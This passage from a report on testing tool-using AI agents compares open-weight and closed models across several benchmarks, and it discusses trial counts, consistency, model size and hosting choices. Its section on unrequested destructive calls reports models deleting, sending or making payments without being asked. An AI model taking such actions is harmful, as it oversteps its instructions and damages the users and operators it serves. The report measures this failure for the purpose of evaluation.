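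6. Choose the number of trials. Five per task are enough for a first comparison of models. Use at least eight to estimate pass^4, and twenty for tasks that move money or can't be undone. For the few actions where a failure would be most costly, run 100 to 300 trials, as the table of plausible failure rates suggests. If the budget is limited and only the average matters, add tasks rather than trials.

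7. Count empty replies, malformed calls and exceeded limits as failures of the model. Repeat trials that failed because of an outage or a confirmed error by the simulated user, and keep a record of how many there were. Apply the same rule to every model.

8. Compare models on the same tasks. For each task, subtract one model's success rate from the other's, then average the differences. To get a margin of error, draw tasks at random with replacement many times, keep all trials of a task together, and recalculate the average each time. If the margin includes zero, the test has not established which model is better.

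9. Repeat part of the test with reworded requests, changed data formats and failing tools. Run the whole test again whenever the model, the prompts or the tools change.

10. Publish the number of tasks and trials, the plain success rate with its margin of error, and pass^k with its formula. Give results for each kind of task, and list unrequested destructive calls, duplicate writes and broken rules separately. Add the cost and time per task, the number of excluded trials with the reasons, and any training on similar tasks. Release the trajectories and grading code if privacy allows, so that others can check the verdicts.

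## How open-weight models compare with closed ones

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, while a closed model runs only on the servers of its maker or the maker's partners. An airline that hosts an open-weight model can keep customer data in-house and train the model on its own tasks, but it may have to accept weaker tool use. In 2025 the best closed models were clearly better at using tools. By late summer 2026 their lead had almost disappeared on several tests, though it remained large on some harder ones.

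The Open Source Initiative's definition requires an open-source model to come with an account of its training data, which open-weight releases often lack. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the definition, and none included this account. A Swiss public consortium did release the weights, data and training code of a national model, but that is unusual. Without the data, outsiders can't check whether an open-weight model was trained on tasks like those in a benchmark, just as they can't for closed models.

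### The first tests, 2023

In 2023 open-weight models generally needed special training before they could call tools usefully, and two of the best-known tests from that year came with training material. API-Bank had 314 annotated dialogues with 73 working tools for testing, and another 1,888 dialogues for training. ToolBench covered 16,464 APIs and supplied 126,486 instructions with solutions, according to Gholami and colleagues. Scores from 2023 can't be compared directly with those below, because neither test measured what later ones do. API-Bank scored models on recorded dialogues, and ToolBench gave them a single instruction with no user to answer questions.

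### Toolathlon, October 2025

*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks in 32 real applications with 604 tools. The applications range from Google Calendar and Notion to Snowflake, a data platform for companies, and most tasks involve more than one application.

In one task, the model has to grade students' programming homework. It finds the submissions in a mailbox, downloads the attached Python files, runs each one, and enters either 10 points or 0 in Canvas, a system for managing courses. Some students submitted several times, and only the latest version counts. In another, the model has to update a company's list of job candidates from their résumés. It must work out from what is already in Notion how to format the entries and where to find out which jobs are still open, because the request doesn't include either detail.

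Two thirds of the tasks start from a prepared state, such as a course with dozens of students. Creating that many Google accounts for every test run would be impractical, so Li and colleagues replaced some services with open-source equivalents that a script can fill and reset. For each task, the model gets only the MCP servers it needs, but it gets all of their tools, an average of 69.9. A separate program for each task compares the final state with the correct one. If the correct answer changes over time, as with a list of Nvidia's shareholders, the program looks up the current answer. Writing each task took a graduate student four to six hours.

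Each model attempted every task three times, with at most 100 steps per attempt. The table shows results for six of the 17 configurations as percentages, along with the average number of steps.

| Model | Weights | Success rate | At least one of three | All three | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 38.6 | 51.9 | 20.4 | 20.2 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 30.6 | 43.5 | 16.7 | 18.7 |
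| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 10.5 | 21.3 | 2.8 | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Open | 20.1 | 27.8 | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | Open | 18.8 | 29.6 | 9.3 | 27.9 |
| Kimi K2 | Open | 13.0 | 22.2 | 5.6 | 26.6 |

The best closed model solved almost twice as many tasks as the best open one. But the two groups' scores overlapped, since DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp beat OpenAI's o3 and both Gemini models. On the online shop tasks, DeepSeek and GLM-4.6 each scored 30.3%, while GPT-5 scored 12.1%. There were only about a dozen such tasks, however.

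Every model made tool calls that failed, but how often this happened had no significant relation to success. Calls to tools that don't exist probably did more harm, but the leading models rarely made them. Most models did worse after a tool returned a very long result, such as the source code of a whole web page. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did better on the third of tasks that took the most steps than on the middle third. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that models often failed because they stopped exploring too early.

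### Toolathlon since then

The gap narrowed on the public leaderboard for Toolathlon (*The Tool Decathlon*). In March 2026, it listed GPT-5.4 at 54.6% and the best open model, MiniMax-M2.1, at 40.7%. MiniMax-M2.1's entry dates from late December 2025, so an open model had passed Claude Sonnet 4.5's October score within about two months, though by then the closed models had moved further ahead.

In June 2026 the developers released a final version, Toolathlon-Verified, after people had reviewed the prompts, correct answers and grading programs. The newest scores for open models come from *GLM-5.3*, a model card from the Chinese company Z.ai that includes figures up to mid-August 2026. Z.ai obtained the Toolathlon scores for all models from the benchmark's official evaluation service, so it didn't grade its own model.

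| Date | Version | Best closed model listed | Best open model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Original | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 38.6% | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, 20.1% |
| March 2026 | Original | GPT-5.4, 54.6% | MiniMax-M2.1, 40.7% |
| August 2026 | Verified | Claude Opus 4.8, 76.2% | Kimi K3, 76.5% |

Part of the rise between March and August probably comes from the corrected tasks, but the correction applies to both open and closed models. Among the other open models, DeepSeek-V4 Pro scored 74.1% and GLM-5.3 73.0%. Among the closed ones, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74.9% and Claude Fable 5 74.7%. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, which Z.ai lists next to the open models, scored 72.5%. With 108 tasks, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

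Z.ai's table leaves out Claude Opus 5, which scored 80.6% in Anthropic's own test. The model's system card explains that Anthropic's software gives results about 3 points higher than the official leaderboard. The official software sometimes produced no trajectory, as in 11 of Claude Opus 4.8's 324 attempts, and the leaderboard counts these as failures. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.9% on Anthropic's software and 76.2% officially. If Claude Opus 5 lost as many points, its official score would be about 77%, level with Kimi K3.

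A developer's claim that its open-weight model matches closed ones can be true when published but out of date a month later. In February, *GLM-5* (2026) reported an average on eight benchmarks comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. By March, GLM-5 stood at 39.2% on Toolathlon's leaderboard, 15 points behind the newer GPT-5.4.

### Near parity in conversations

Two independent studies from 2026 also found open models close to the best closed ones they tested, this time in conversations with a simulated user. In ToolTurns, the test of vague requests and follow-ups, GLM-5.2 resolved 67.9% of requests and Gemma 4 31B 67.5%, against 69.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. In J-tau, the Japanese version of τ-bench, Yano and colleagues obtained these success rates, in percent:

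| Model | Weights | Airline | Shop | Telephone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 90.7 | 84.5 | 99.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 89.3 | 81.6 | 98.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Open | 83.3 | 85.1 | 96.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 84.7 | 83.0 | 90.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 81.3 | 77.5 | 84.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 84.0 | 78.9 | 79.5 |

These results are good evidence that a large open model can handle an airline's customer service about as well as a closed one, but weaker evidence that open models match closed ones in general. Only one of the four closed models in ToolTurns was large, and the other three were small models from OpenAI. J-tau included four large closed models, but its telephone tasks are too easy to separate the best systems.

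J-tau may also favour GLM-5.2 slightly, because GLM-5.2 simulated the customer and helped to find the faulty tasks. Faults that affected only other models could therefore have stayed in the test.

The two studies and Z.ai's table all leave out Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so it is still unclear how open-weight models compare with the closed models of November 2026.

### A lag of about four months

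Another measure of the gap is how long open models take to reach the level of closed ones. Mozilla estimated this lag at about 4.4 months in September 2026. It fitted separate trends to the time horizons of open and closed models, using data from the organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes to do it, at which the model succeeds 50% of the time.

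The closed models' horizon doubled every 5.5 months. In 4.4 months it therefore grows by a factor of

2^(4.4 / 5.5) = 1.74

which is the ratio that Mozilla gives between the two groups. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, so an open model 4.4 months behind it would have one of about 7 hours. Mozilla concludes that either kind of model can do tasks of under eight hours. But at its horizon a model still fails half the time, which few companies would accept.

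The research group Epoch AI finds a similar lag of four months using a different method. On its index, which combines many benchmarks, open models have trailed closed ones by 8 points on average, and by 5 points on 1 September 2026.

The estimate is more credible because two independent methods gave nearly the same result, though both measure general ability and METR's tasks are mostly about software. Mozilla promotes open models, and it calls its calculation a simplified reproduction. In its fit, the open models' horizon doubles every 3.9 months. At these rates, open models would catch up with closed ones in about eleven months, but a small error in either trend would change that date a lot.

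### Long and difficult tasks

GLM-5.2 nearly matched Claude Fable 5 in J-tau, but the gap is wider on tasks that take many hours. Terminal-Bench tests models on work they do through a command line. On version 2.1, GLM-5.2 scored 81.0% and Claude Fable 5 scored 88.0%, according to Z.ai. On version 3.0, which has 74 harder tasks, the benchmark's developers measured 5.1% for GLM-5.2, 33.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 34.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7-point gap on the easier version therefore greatly understated the difference in what the models can do.

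Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, closed most of this gap. It scored 28.3% on version 3.0 in Z.ai's own test, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 with 21.1%. Closed models have also improved since then. In tests that Anthropic published in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Claude Fable 5 scored 42.0% on version 4.0, which allows more time for each task. Those tests did not include any open models.

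AutomationBench, a test from the automation company Zapier, shows why public results need caution. A model has to complete a business process in a simulated company with 47 apps, searching for the right operations and following written rules. Z.ai ran version 1.0.6, presumably on Zapier's published tasks, while Zapier's leaderboard uses private ones. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

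| Model | Z.ai's test | Leaderboard with private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 48.2 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 46.7 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.2 | 17.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.8 | 19.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 41.0 | 17.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 26.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 31.4 |

In Z.ai's test, the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored higher than the closed models. The closed models scored less than half as much on the private tasks as they did in that test, so the private tasks are harder or less familiar. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 have no private scores, so it is unclear whether they would still lead on those tasks. Two newer closed models are also well ahead of the ones that the open models beat.

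Long tasks produce long conversations, and open models may have more trouble finding information in them. Mozilla cites a test in which a model has to retrieve several pieces of information from a text of a million tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model, found 89% of them, while DeepSeek-V4 Pro, an open one, found 41%. A model that works for hours on a large project could run into this problem, but the flight example would never get that long.

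### Small models

An open model that fits on one inexpensive graphics card is far weaker than the large models in the tables above. J-tau tested four sizes of Qwen3.5, so its results show the effect of size within one model family. The table includes only the tasks that needed no changes for the Japanese version, and empty or malformed output counts as failure.

| Parameters | Shop, English | Shop, Japanese | Telephone, English | Telephone, Japanese |
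|---|---|---|---|---|
| 397 billion | 90.0 | 82.9 | 98.5 | 96.2 |
| 27 billion | 85.8 | 71.3 | 97.4 | 89.8 |
| 9 billion | 72.1 | 35.4 | 80.1 | 50.0 |
| 4 billion | 52.5 | 5.0 | 52.0 | 33.6 |

In English, the model with 27 billion parameters scored within 5 points of one almost fifteen times its size, but success rates fell quickly among models with fewer than 27 billion. The smaller models' scores also dropped far more when the conversation was in Japanese. The 4-billion-parameter model sometimes switched to another language halfway through and confused family names with given names. Training can make up for some of this loss. The Japanese model llm-jp-4.1-8b scored 61.3% on the same shop tasks in Japanese, only 5 points less than in English.

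Among larger models, size matters less than how recent the model is and how its maker trained it. In ToolTurns, Qwen3.6-27B matched the older Qwen3.5-397B, with 61.0% against 60.9%, and Gemma 4 31B came within half a point of GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters. But a medium-sized model can be excellent on one test and mediocre on another. In J-tau, Gemma 4 31B scored 51.3% on the airline tasks and 44.4% on the telephone tasks, while Qwen3.5-27B scored 84.7% and 89.8%.

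### Consistency

A model with a good average success rate can still be unreliable, and the evidence is mixed on whether open models are more prone to this. In Microsoft's ThinkingBox tests, Kimi-K3 trailed Claude Opus 5 by 9 points in average success but by 30 points in the estimated chance of succeeding twenty times in a row.

Two older models, the open Qwen3-32B and the closed GPT-4.1, succeeded in 47% and 46% of attempts respectively on CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard*, from a 2026 competition for agents. However, GPT-4.1 solved 37% of the tasks in all three attempts, compared with 31% for Qwen3-32B.

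On Toolathlon, however, an open model can be more consistent than a closed one. GLM-5 averaged 39.2% and solved 25.9% of the tasks in all three attempts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 38.6% but solved only 20.4% in all three. Another open model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, averaged only 4 points less than GLM-5 but solved just 16.7% in all three. Consistency therefore seems to depend on the particular model rather than on whether its weights are open. For the strongest current models, though, the ThinkingBox result is stronger evidence because it uses twenty attempts per task and newer models.

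### Unrequested destructive calls

Small open models that specialise in tool use can score very well on BFCL, but some of them also delete things, send things or make payments without being asked. When Kovalenko and Redchych counted conversations with such unrequested calls as failures, Llama-xLAM-2-8B fell behind Claude Sonnet 5.5, both in the basic conversations and on average across BFCL's four multi-turn categories. Llama-xLAM-2-8B averaged 70.1% across those categories under the official scoring and 53.6% under the stricter one, compared with 64.9% and 59.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

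Sonnet, the Claude model, made more read calls before acting than Llama-xLAM-2-8B did. Extra reads use tokens but do no damage. In the 200 basic conversations, Sonnet made 459 read calls beyond the reference solution and 17 unrequested destructive calls, compared with 67 extra read calls and 48 unrequested destructive calls for Llama-xLAM-2-8B.

Unrequested destructive calls look more like a result of narrow training than of open weights. In the same conversations, the general-purpose Qwen3-4B made 19 such calls, while the closed Claude Haiku 5.5 made 24. All the open models in this study had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so it doesn't show whether GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 would delete or pay for things without being asked.

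### Where and how the model runs

The maker of a closed model usually controls the software that serves it. Many companies can host the same open weights, and each makes its own choices about the following:

- **Numerical precision.** Hosts often store the parameters with fewer bits to save memory, which can change the output. The loss is not always serious: Gemma 4 31B did well in ToolTurns with only 4 bits per parameter.
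- **Context length.** A host may accept shorter conversations than the model can handle. Kovalenko and Redchych limited their models to about 65,000 tokens or less, and between 1 and 62 of the 200 longest conversations per model failed because they no longer fitted.
- **Default settings.** GLM-5.3 has three levels of reasoning effort, and Z.ai recommends the highest for reproducing its scores. Another setting controls whether earlier reasoning is cleared from the conversation. A host that sets either differently offers what is in effect a different model.
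- **The parser.** The serving software has to recognise a tool call in the model's text. With BFCL's standard decoder for Phi-4-mini, not one call came through in the 200 basic conversations, and the model scored zero.

The same model can even give different results on the same computer. Kovalenko and Redchych set their open models to almost always choose the most probable token. Between two runs under nearly identical conditions, 22 to 147 of the 800 conversations still changed from success to failure or from failure to success. The serving software processes several requests together, which causes tiny numerical differences, and a long chain of reasoning can amplify them. Qwen3-8B, which reasons before every call, varied the most.

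None of these studies ran the same weights at several commercial hosts, so they show how differences can arise but not how large they are in practice. A company choosing a host should therefore run its own tasks there rather than rely on the score in the model card. It should first check how many calls are malformed or missing, because these failures are easy to count and often have a simple fix.

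Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers suggests that open models are held back more by the difficulty of running them than by poor performance. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. High computing costs were the most common complaint (27%), ahead of maintenance (24%) and the difficulty of deployment (23%), while only 17% of the developers complained that performance was not good enough. Mozilla blames a lack of good tooling rather than budgets, but given the complaints about computing costs, money probably plays a part.

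### What explains the gap

Size explains why models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters do badly, but it can't explain the remaining difference between the largest models. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters but solved only 5% of the Terminal-Bench 3.0 tasks.

A single score can be misleading if the model works poorly with the harness, as probably happened with Kimi-K3 in J-tau. Some comparisons also mix harnesses. On Toolathlon's March leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 ran on Anthropic's own agent software, while the open models used the benchmark's default. Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 on Terminal-Bench in Claude Code, a harness that Anthropic built for its own models. Such mismatches may account for several points on a given test, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap on Terminal-Bench 3.0, where GLM-5.2 and Claude Fable 5 used the same harness.

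The best evidence points to the training that comes after pretraining. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every improvement to this later stage:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon-Verified | 59.9 | 73.0 |
| AutomationBench | 26.2 | 48.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 4.6 | 28.3 |

The base model was therefore already good enough to close most of the gap between GLM-5.2 and its closed rivals, so a lack of computing power for pretraining can't explain why GLM-5.2 trailed them on these tests. But training after pretraining also takes a lot of computing power, and Z.ai's model card doesn't show how much of the gain came from more computation and how much from better training tasks.

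Szot and colleagues showed in experiments with invented apps that more varied practice tasks can greatly improve a small model. If the same holds for the largest models, open developers can close much of the gap with closed models in one release by building better environments, as Z.ai may have done. Closed developers can use the same method, which would help explain why the gap keeps reopening.
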